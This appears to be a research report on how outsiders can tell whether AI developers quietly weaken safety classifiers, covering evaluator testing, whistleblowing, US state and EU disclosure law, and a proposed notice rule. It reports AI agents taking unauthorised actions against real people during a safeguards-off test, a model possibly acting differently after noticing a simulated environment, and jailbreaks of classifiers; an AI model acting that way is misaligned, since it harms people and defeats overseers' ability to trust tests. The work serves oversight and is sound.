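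These results describe what the model may do when nothing blocks it. The institute noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to stop this behaviour. The public version is also more restricted. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that this version helps with defensive work such as reviewing and patching code but refuses more advanced requests, including for code that demonstrates an exploit. The model may also have behaved differently in the simulation after noticing signs that its surroundings weren't real.

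Evaluators have a good reason to switch classifiers off, because if a guarded model fails at an attack, they can't tell whether it lacked the skill or the classifier stopped it. OpenAI gives this reason for an earlier test in July, in which UK AISI disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers "to measure underlying capability". AISI found that in 10 of the test's 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. SecurityBrief UK reported that AISI stressed these configurations weren't commercially available and didn't reflect ordinary public use.

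The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% therefore means that OpenAI's classifiers may have more attacks to stop, not that OpenAI weakened them between the two models. If the classifiers blocked 90% (an invented figure) of the attacks each model would otherwise complete, and the model gave up after a block, completed attacks would fall to 0.63% of runs for Sol and 2.92% for Astra. For Astra to match Sol's 0.63%, the classifiers would have to block about 97.8%.

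The same caution applies to later results. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The institute had again disabled the safeguards. It had also left out human defenders, and a mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than intended. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that, according to the institute, the public versions have guardrails against cyberattacks that the tested models lacked.

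To tell whether the public safeguard had weakened, the institute would have to run the tasks with OpenAI's production classifiers on, before and after an update.

### Change logs and whistleblowers

Employees who run a safeguard can see its settings, its failures and the reasons for changing it. Some of this information reaches the public through change logs. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 and added a dated log when it revised the text six days later. In one entry, the company reported that it had expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, including the fact that observing no failures doesn't prove the model is reliable everywhere.

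Such a log records changes to the document. A company may edit the document without changing the safeguard, and it may have no reason to update a launch report when it later raises a threshold. To track the safeguard, readers would need a log of changes to its thresholds, rules, exemptions and fallback models. Developers presumably keep such records internally, since they would struggle to reverse a faulty update without them.

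Companies sometimes disclose their own lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its scaling policy and reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The review shows Anthropic was willing to report small failures, but outsiders can't tell from it whether there were larger ones.

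An employee might report a change that the company doesn't. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, staff could anonymously report possible violations to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy. The company promised to protect them from retaliation and to send reports about the officer's own conduct to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, in ways that could discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. In March 2026, it published an updated procedure with more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

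These channels work best when someone has broken a written rule, but a safeguard can be weakened without breaking one. Suppose a policy requires "robust" classifiers and a manager raises the threshold to reduce complaints. An employee might think the change is dangerous but have no rule to cite. The May 2025 footnote had a similar effect. Before the amendment, an engineer who realised that a colleague could steal the weights might have had a violation to report. Afterwards, the same weakness could be within the rules if that colleague counted as a sophisticated insider.

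A whistleblower's evidence also depends on their job. Someone who saw the old and new recall figures can establish that a classifier became weaker, while someone who heard about the change in a meeting can mainly tell others where to look. Documents help in either case, as they did in Reuters' reporting on Meta's handling of scam advertisements.

People who come forward may lose their jobs, and legal protection varies, so the absence of a whistleblower is weak evidence that no safeguard was changed. This is especially true when only a few people know about a change and the company could guess who had spoken.

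### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company but doesn't belong to it, and could in principle see what employees see and report it as freely as an outsider. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the idea on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match the commitment.

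To expose a weakened safeguard, an evaluator working in the company's office would first need to see the live settings and the exemption list, and to keep a working copy of each earlier classifier. They could then test the old and current versions on the same new harmful prompts, which customers can't do. Talking to staff without this access would not be enough.

Anthropic says in its risk report that it regularly sends identical test prompts to its own platform, AWS and Google Cloud to check that its classifiers block the same content on each. If it keeps the results and hasn't changed the prompts, it has a record of how its production classifiers treated them over time. An evaluator could compare this record with the company's public announcements to look for a fall in blocking that the company never mentioned, but would also need new prompts.

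Independence matters as much as access. An evaluator whom the company pays, selects and can dismiss has a reason to be lenient. Even a government body may have limited control over how its findings appear. OpenAI described the results of UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5's safeguards in its own words in the system card. But the institute itself announced its findings about Astra in September and about the July incident, so readers don't have to rely on the companies' summaries of those.

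An embedded evaluator should have the right to publish a finding without the company's approval, perhaps after a short delay so the company can fix a vulnerability. If the details must stay secret, the evaluator could still say that a classifier became weaker on a particular topic. It would also help if someone outside the company chose and paid the evaluators, and if they were replaced periodically, since people who work alongside a team for years may come to share its assumptions.

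Anthropic's existing arrangements are narrower. Its May 2025 policy provided for a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its main procedures. Reviewers could confirm that the board had approved a change to the security standard, as the policy required, without considering whether the change made the model weights easier to steal.

### Ranking the evidence

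The ranking below puts first the evidence that does most to establish whether a production safeguard became weaker.

| Rank | Evidence | Did the safeguard change? | Did it become weaker? | Did the developer disclose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An independent test of the old and new production systems on the same harmful prompts | Yes, if the difference is large enough to detect | Yes, for the topics and attacks tested | No, unless someone also checks the public statements |
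| 2 | Internal settings and test results, from an embedded evaluator, a court case or a whistleblower | Yes, usually with a date | Yes, if they include comparable results for both versions | They may show what staff knew and decided not to publish |
| 3 | The developer's own announcement with before-and-after figures | Yes | Yes, if the figures measure recall and the developer is honest | Yes |
| 4 | Dated public rules, redlines and published prompts | Yes, for the written rule | Sometimes for the rule, but not for the system | Yes, for the rule |
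| 5 | A general statement that a safeguard changed | Yes, if the statement is accurate | No | Partly |
| 6 | An independent test of one guarded configuration | No | No, but it provides a baseline | No |
| 7 | Suspicious timing or an allegation without records | No, but it suggests where to look | No | No |
| 8 | A test with the safeguard switched off | No | No | No |

Internal records rank second because the company usually designed the tests and may have graded them generously. They can still be more useful than an independent test for establishing what the company knew. Dated public documents would rank first if the only question were whether the company disclosed a change. They are also the best evidence in the developer's defence, since a changelog entry from the time of the change disproves a claim that the company told nobody.

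The order of the tests here does not reflect their quality. UK AISI's work with the classifiers off comes last because it addresses a different question, and it may be the best available evidence of how much harm a failed classifier could allow.

The amendment of May 2025 belongs in the fourth rank, with good evidence about the requirement and almost none about Anthropic's actual security. The published rules in the Raine case also belong there. xAI's first statement about Grok and most of the risk report's list of changes are fifth-rank evidence. UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 was sixth-rank evidence, but it could have moved to the top rank if the institute had been able to repeat its attack on the final configuration. CAISI's tests of Fable 5's safeguards from before and after July 2026 came closest to the top rank, but no comparison of the two is public.

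## What does the law require a developer to say when a safeguard changes?

As of December 2026, developers in the United States can usually raise a classifier's threshold without telling anyone. State laws on the most powerful AI models require notice when a company changes its written safety framework or releases a substantially modified model, but changing a threshold may not count as either. A developer that follows the European Union's code of practice would probably have to tell the European Commission, though not necessarily the public. In both places, a developer takes a legal risk if it keeps advertising the result from before the change.

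Suppose Halden releases a powerful model in January 2026 and publishes a report claiming that its classifier caught 95 of 100 harmful requests about chemical weapons. In December it raises the classifier's threshold, and the classifier now catches 85. Halden leaves the model unchanged and announces nothing. The company earns more than $500 million a year and has customers in California, New York, Illinois and the EU.

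### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

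A large developer has to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it applies safeguards and reviews whether they are adequate. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material".

Halden's duty therefore depends on what it wrote in its framework. If it promised to catch at least 90% of harmful requests and lowers that figure to 80%, it must publish the change. If it leaves the 90% figure in place but catches only 85%, it is breaking its own framework, which can lead to a penalty, but this rule doesn't require it to announce the breach. If it promised only "robust" classifiers, it may have nothing to publish and no clear promise to break, which gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

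This rule would now cover a change like Anthropic's May 2025 amendment to its security standard, if the change counted as material.

SB 53 also requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Halden can argue that it changed only the software around its model. A critic could reply that the law defines an AI model broadly, as a "machine-based system" that generates outputs, and that Halden's system now gives different outputs. Halden seems to have the better argument, because the law identifies frontier models by the computation used to train them, and changing a threshold doesn't affect that. Halden also has some control over whether it must report, because its framework has to describe how the company decides when a modification is substantial enough.

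Anthropic announced both the biology classifier it rewrote for Fable 5 in August 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, but on this reading the law probably required it to publish a report only for Fable 5.1.

A transparency report might not include the new threshold anyway. It has to state the model's intended uses and general restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. The law doesn't specifically require a recall figure, and developers can redact trade secrets or details that would endanger public safety. They have to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

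### When an old claim becomes misleading

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Halden's claim was true in January, and staying silent about the new threshold isn't a statement. But if a salesperson tells a customer in 2027 that the classifier catches 95%, Halden has made a new, false claim.

A web page that Halden leaves online is a harder case because the law doesn't specify whether an old claim counts as a new statement while it remains up. The wording would probably matter, since "In January 2026, our classifier caught 95 of 100 test requests" is still true, while "our classifier catches 95% of harmful requests" is not. The law also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Halden might rely on this exemption if it had forgotten the page, but less easily if an employee had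 pointed out the error.

This rule covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Halden's chemistry classifier is relevant to such a risk. A classifier that blocks hacking advice may not be, and a self-harm classifier isn't, so the rule wouldn't cover changes like those the Raine family alleges.

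The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million. The penalty section applies only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also avoid misleading statements and report serious incidents.

### Reports that only the regulator sees

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

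Raising a threshold isn't such an incident. Even a universal jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon probably doesn't qualify until someone gets hurt or suffers other harm on a catastrophic scale. The definition does include one kind of event that requires no harm, in which a model deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. That doesn't apply to the test case, because Halden's own staff changed the safeguard.

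If someone later used Halden's model in a chemical attack that injured 60 people, Halden would have to report the attack. The report would have to include the date, why the attack qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. It wouldn't specifically have to include recent changes to the safeguards.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual summary of them without company names, so customers may never learn that a report concerned the product they use. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries, usually every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. These wouldn't normally cover a classifier that guards the public service.

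Members of the public can also report incidents, but a tester's finding that Halden blocks fewer requests than before is evidence of a change and does not meet the legal definition of an incident.

### New York and Illinois from 2027

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it doesn't apply to anything Halden does in December 2026. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's law, with the same computation and revenue thresholds and nearly the same rules on frameworks, modified models and misleading statements. The New York act covers models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, even if a developer like Halden has its headquarters elsewhere.

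Under New York's RAISE Act, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The limits were previously $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Customers can't sue under the act.

New York's act does not currently require developers to give notice when a safeguard changes, but it lets a new state office add reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office could use this power to make developers report any change that lowers a classifier's recall by a set amount, without the need for a new law.

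The office, called DIGIT, opened its portal on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. Large developers must register there by 1 January and update their registration if the reported information changes materially. The act's list of that information includes owners, addresses and contacts, but not classifier settings.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same 30-day limit for publishing a changed framework and the same kind of report for new or substantially modified models. The three states differ more in how quickly they want to hear about incidents and in whether anyone checks the developer's work:

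| Duty | Who receives the information | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a materially changed framework and a justification | The public | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report on a new or substantially modified model | The public | By deployment | By deployment | By deployment |
| Report a critical safety incident | State authorities | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
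| Have an independent audit | The auditor, then state authorities and the public | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't delay the report by prolonging its investigation.

The Illinois audit applies to large developers from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. According to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be public within 30 days. The auditor checks whether Halden follows the law and its own framework. If the framework promises to catch 90% of harmful requests, an auditor who reads the test results should notice that the classifier catches only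 85%. But if the framework contains only general promises, Halden could pass the audit with a weaker classifier. In the test case, the new threshold would also have been in use for at least a year before the first audit.

Illinois leaves enforcement to its Attorney General, and customers can't sue under this act either, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains.

New York also launched a state research centre at Binghamton University in November to test advanced models independently. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* identifies a possible gap, since the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. If those disclosures exclude internal settings and old versions of a classifier, the centre would face many of the same difficulties as other outside testers.

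### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the state laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep technical documentation up to date, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

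The act doesn't require Halden to announce every change to a classifier, but Halden must have accurate documentation in case the AI Office asks for it. The documentation must include the results of the model's evaluations and, where applicable, an explanation of how the system's software components fit together. A classifier could well be one of those components.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has more specific rules. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the code to show it complies with the AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. A signatory gives the AI Office a safety report on each model with systemic risk that describes the safeguards and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, so a signatory can't leave a classifier out of the report just because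 it is separate from the model.

A signatory has to update this report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its explanation no longer holds in some material respect. If Halden justified releasing the model by citing a classifier that misses 5 harmful requests in 100, an increase to 15 would probably require an update. If it had shown that the risk would be acceptable even with 20 misses, it could reasonably leave the report unchanged. Halden makes this judgement first, but the AI Office can challenge it.

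Halden would have to finish the update within a reasonable time and give it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. Signatories also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. So a threshold change that Halden considered too minor for an immediate update might appear in a later report.

Under the code, signatories publish summaries of their reports, including updates, only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Otherwise, Halden could tell the AI Office about the 85% and leave customers with the January figure.

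Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and other information, and it can evaluate a model itself if the information is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. To do so, it can require access through an API or to source code, which few outside testers get. It can also ask a provider to fix violations and, in serious cases, to add safeguards or withdraw the model. The Commission could compare Halden's old and new classifiers only if Halden has kept the old one.

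The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests. If the AI Office asks Halden for the current recall and Halden replies with the January figure, that reply could be a separate violation, regardless of what Halden should have reported earlier.

Halden can't use the act's transition period, which gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, came out early enough to qualify.

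### Advertising an old demo

US consumer-protection law applies to ordinary sales claims, including claims about risks too small for the frontier AI laws to cover. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

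Suppose nobody found a universal jailbreak in Halden's public demo, and Halden still advertises this result beside its product after raising the classifier's threshold. Even if every word about the demo is true, the advertisement may be deceptive if reasonable customers would conclude that the demo's classifier protects the product they are buying. If Halden clearly disclosed, next to the claim, that it had changed the system since the demo, a deception case would be much harder to win. Disclosing the change only on page 12 of a technical report would help Halden less.

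Complete silence is usually easier to defend. The tractor maker International Harvester failed to warn owners adequately that hot fuel could spurt from the tank. In 1984, the FTC decided that this failure was not deceptive, because simply not mentioning something doesn't normally mislead people. It did find the failure unfair, a separate violation that usually requires substantial harm to consumers. Halden's change might cause no visible harm for years, so an unfairness case would be difficult.

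Halden could also argue that customers don't choose a chatbot for its chemical weapons classifier, but this argument might fail if Halden had advertised the 95%, because the FTC generally presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety are material. The argument may still be true of many customers, and the people most at risk from a weaker classifier may never have bought the product.

Anthropic's 2025 demo would be a weak basis for such a case because the company disclosed differences between the demo and the deployed system when it launched Opus 4.

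In a first deception case, the FTC usually seeks an order to stop, and breaking that order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. State attorneys general can also act under their own laws. The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that many states have sued AI companies over harmful chatbot conversations, generally under broad consumer-protection laws. On 17 November 2026, New York's Attorney General announced a unit that will enforce the RAISE Act and protect consumers from harms caused by new technology. In response, the law firm Crowell & Moring advised companies to ensure their public claims about AI match their documented practices. For Halden, that would mean checking the 95% claim every time an engineer changed the threshold.

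### Protection for employees

An engineer at Halden would know about the new threshold long before any regulator did. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Halden can't punish such an employee for reporting to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk.

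If Halden still claims 95%, the engineer can report the claim as possibly misleading. If Halden has stopped making the claim and its framework is vague, the engineer has to base the report on the danger itself, and it is debatable whether ten more misses per 100 are dangerous enough to qualify. SB 53 doesn't protect the engineer for telling a journalist.

An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the report. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter, except that a report isn't shared with any director or officer it accuses.

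Illinois requires a similar channel, with anonymous reports, monthly updates and quarterly summaries. California's SB 53 already contains all three, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as going beyond California.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. In September 2026, the state's Attorney General urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

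The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the act. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or if the public is in imminent danger.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor with enough access might notice Halden's new threshold, and so might the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised. But the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty under the accord. Consumer-protection law might apply if a company falsely told customers that it was following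 the accord.

### The test case under each rule

The answers below assume that Halden raises the threshold in December 2026, leaves the model and its published framework unchanged, and announces nothing.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must Halden report the new threshold? | Who would be told, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, changes to the framework | In force | No, unless the change requires new wording in the framework | The public, within 30 days |
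| SB 53, substantially modified models | In force | Unclear, but probably not | The public, by deployment |
| SB 53, misleading statements | In force | No, but repeating the 95% claim could be a violation | Nobody automatically |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | No; later changes would get much the same answers as in California, unless the state adds rules | The public or DIGIT, depending on the duty |
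| Illinois's SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | No; later changes would get much the same answers as in California, though an audit might reveal a broken promise | The public or state authorities, depending on the duty |
| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission can enforce it | No automatic notice for each change, but Halden must keep its documentation accurate | The AI Office, on request |
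| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Probably, if Halden signed it and relied on the 95% to justify the risk | The AI Office, within five business days of the confirmed update |
| US consumer-protection law | In force | No general duty, but Halden may have to correct or withdraw an old claim that now misleads customers | Customers, while the claim is in use |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No legal duty | Nobody automatically |

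## What should an honest notice of a safeguard change contain?

An honest notice should state what the developer changed, how much harmful and harmless content the safeguard stopped before and after, and which earlier claims no longer hold. The developer doesn't have to reveal its thresholds or explain how to get past the classifier. It doesn't have to announce every change, since many are too small to affect anyone's decisions.

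### Who relies on the old claim

Suppose a company builds a school chatbot on Halden's model and decides not to pay for its own filter, because Halden advertises that its classifier catches 95% of harmful chemistry requests. If Halden lets recall fall to 85% without saying so, three times as many of these requests get through, and the company has no reason to reconsider. Researchers may go on citing the 95%, and a government may rely on it when deciding how closely to watch the model.

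A demo's publicity can mislead people for even longer. Anthropic's post about its week-long demo is still online, and it doesn't explain how the classifiers deployed that May differed from the demo's.

Requiring a company to publish recall for the old and new versions would be useful even if few people read the notice, because its engineers would have to test both before raising a threshold.

Developers rarely publish such notices. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Eight publish release notes, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in them. None publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the system answering requests is the one described in the safety evaluation. Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results, so the cause doesn't seem to be a lack of testing.

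Abraham and Bucknall define a "silent update" as an undisclosed change that materially affects how a system behaves for its users. The term covers changes to a safety classifier even if the model stays the same, and changes that make a safeguard stricter as well as those that weaken it.

### Would a notice help attackers?

If Halden announces that recall on questions about toxins has fallen from 95% to 85%, attackers learn which subject to try. A list of missed prompts would help them much more. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that disclosing specific safeguards such as classifiers could expose vulnerabilities, but suggests that developers can limit public disclosures to redacted documents or general descriptions.

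Secrecy also hides a loosened classifier from honest customers better than from attackers. Attackers can discover the change by sending harmful prompts, which most customers aren't allowed to do.

Developers can share more with evaluators than with the public. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of disclosure to evaluators. At the minimal level, a developer lists its safeguards and the types of incidents it tracks. At the next level, it adds measurements of how well its classifiers work. At the highest level, it also shares details such as filter thresholds and the classifiers' weights.

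The same distinctions are useful for public notices. An attacker who had the classifier's weights could test thousands of jailbreaks on a private computer without the developer noticing. A recall figure gives no comparable help, so publishing one is usually a reasonable risk.

### What software companies do about flaws

The argument for secrecy is strongest when a developer knows about a jailbreak it hasn't fixed yet. Software companies have long faced this problem, and many handle it through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw, the software's maker and sometimes a coordinator agree on when to make it public.

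One such coordinator is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It checks a report and contacts the maker. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it normally publishes the flaw after 45 days, whether or not the maker has a fix. It currently counts those days, typically, from its first attempt to contact the maker, so a maker can't gain time by ignoring the message. The centre may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair requires changes to a core part of an operating system. If the maker disagrees with the centre's assessment, the centre publishes the maker's statement too.

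This procedure suits jailbreaks that outsiders find. The developer can keep the technique secret while it works on a patch, but only until a known date. Forty-five days should be plenty for most jailbreaks, since Anthropic said in 2025 that it could often patch its classifiers within ten days.

Some jailbreaks need more secrecy than others. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed scoring each one on how much capability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. Anthropic intended the scores to guide how quickly developers respond, but developers could also use them to decide what to publish. A powerful technique that only one researcher knows should stay secret until the developer has patched it. Keeping quiet about a technique that is already on a public forum mainly prevents customers from finding out about it.

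The comparison with software works less well for changes the developer makes on purpose. A developer that raises a threshold has no fix planned, so if it waited for one before announcing the change, it would never announce it. If Halden thinks a drop in recall is too dangerous to disclose, that is a good reason not to make the change.

Customers also have fewer ways to protect themselves than users of ordinary software, who can often install a patch or turn off the program when they learn of a flaw. A business that uses Halden's model can add its own filter or change supplier, but it can't repair Halden's classifier, and people whom a chemical attack might harm can do nothing. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* warns that knowledge of a flaw can increase attackers' advantage when the people running the software can't reduce the risk. Developers should therefore publish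 less about how a jailbreak works than software companies publish about a flaw.

### How medical AI gets updated

Another objection is that classifiers change too often for a notice each time. Makers of medical AI have a similar problem, because they want to update their software by retraining it without seeking new approval each time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets them get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

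The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan in which the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make a listed change without a new application if the change passes tests with pass marks set beforehand. It keeps the test data separate from the training data and compares each new version with both the original device and the latest one. If a change fails for a reason the manufacturer can't resolve, it records the failure and doesn't release the change.

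The FDA also recommends updating the product's labelling to describe the changes and the current performance, leaving out trade secrets where appropriate. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025, and a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the same three parts.

A test of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease from chest scans, shows how such a comparison works. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran the old and new versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version identified 37 of the 83 and the old one 34, so the new version's recall was 3.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better. The plan allowed recall to be at most 10 points lower, so the new version passed. Several members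 of the team work for the manufacturer, but they published enough figures for readers to see that the new version wasn't clearly better.

This test requires the company to rule out a large loss. Otherwise, it could test a few prompts, find no significant difference and claim that nothing changed. Suppose Halden's old classifier catches 95 of 100 harmful prompts and the new one catches 94, because it misses three that the old one caught and catches two that the old one missed. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −5.4 to +3.4 points, so the share of missed requests could have doubled. With 10,000 prompts and the same proportions, the interval is only −1.4 to −0.6 points, and Halden can be fairly sure that recall fell, but only slightly.

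A ten-point margin would be far too generous for a classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests, because a drop of nine points would nearly triple the misses, from 5% to 14%. It makes more sense to limit the increase in misses, for example to half the original rate. Halden's recall could then fall to 92.5% before it had to publish a notice, while a classifier that caught 99.7% could fall only to 99.55%.

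Halden also needs to compare each new version with the one in its last public notice. Otherwise, ten updates that each lower recall by half a percentage point could take it from 95% to 90% without any single update looking important. This rule requires Halden to announce the combined effect of the updates, but not each one separately.

An advance plan would also reduce the risk that required notices discourage developers from improving their classifiers. Suppose a retrained classifier stops a dangerous jailbreak but misses slightly more requests on another topic. A developer that had to announce every small loss might keep the old classifier to avoid bad publicity. If it had published acceptable margins beforehand, it could install the better classifier and record the result.

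The most open developer may still attract the most criticism for disclosing larger losses, as Anthropic did when it documented Fable 5's hidden limit. A rule requiring notices from every developer would reduce this disadvantage, because customers could compare them.

Experience with change control plans for medical devices is still limited. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that only 28 of the 168 machine learning-enabled devices authorised in 2024 had one. The FDA also recommends that a plan contain only a few specific changes, which would be hard for an AI developer, who can't predict next month's jailbreaks. The developer could still describe the type of change in advance, such as retraining on newly discovered attacks, and promise to run the same tests each time.

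An AI developer needs new red teaming as well as a fixed test set because attackers adapt, unlike patients, who don't alter their scans to fool diagnostic software. The developer may also never learn that its classifier missed a harmful request, whereas a missed diagnosis may come to light when the patient gets worse.

### A rule with three levels

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A change that adds a dangerous ability or significantly alters refusals would require a full re-evaluation. Measurable drift in answers to a large set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to a component such as a classifier or system prompt would require a logged disclosure within a fixed period. They present any numerical thresholds as illustrations and leave open how to set them.

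The rule below is a new proposal that combines Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger with the time limits used for software flaws and the advance tests used for medical devices. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Who receives the information | Which changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The scope changes; misses rise by more than half or false positives double on any main topic or surface; flagged users start getting more capable help; a surface loses a safeguard; a new group of users becomes exempt; the developer stops offline monitoring | On the day of a planned change, or within five working days of an urgent one |
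| An outside evaluator, in confidence | All of the above with full details, plus exact thresholds, unpatched jailbreaks, smaller losses on especially dangerous topics, large increases in exemptions and a new guarded model | At the same time as the change, or as soon as the developer confirms a jailbreak |
| Nobody outside, but the developer keeps a record | Retraining, repairs and cost savings that pass the published tests on every main topic and surface | At the time of the change, with current recall published every three months |

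Under this rule, Halden would have to announce the drop from 95% to 85%. It would also have to announce removing pesticides from the scope, even if recall on the remaining topics rose. A cheaper classifier that performed as well as the old one would need only an internal record, as long as Halden's test was large enough to rule out a substantial loss. Publishing recall every three months would keep small changes from making the January figure increasingly misleading.

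The five working days are for patches that can't wait. A developer can act quickly and still inform users, as Anthropic did when it announced its stricter cyber classifier of July 2026 the day before Fable 5 returned. Anthropic could have added the false-positive rates later.

A developer may also need to correct a claim even if it hasn't changed the safeguard. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a developer that keeps testing its safeguards after launch and responds to new attacks before the estimated risk crosses a fixed limit. If Halden discovers that a new jailbreak defeats its classifier, it should tell the evaluator immediately and stop advertising the 95% figure. It can keep the technique secret for up to 45 days, and only the evaluator should be able to extend that period.

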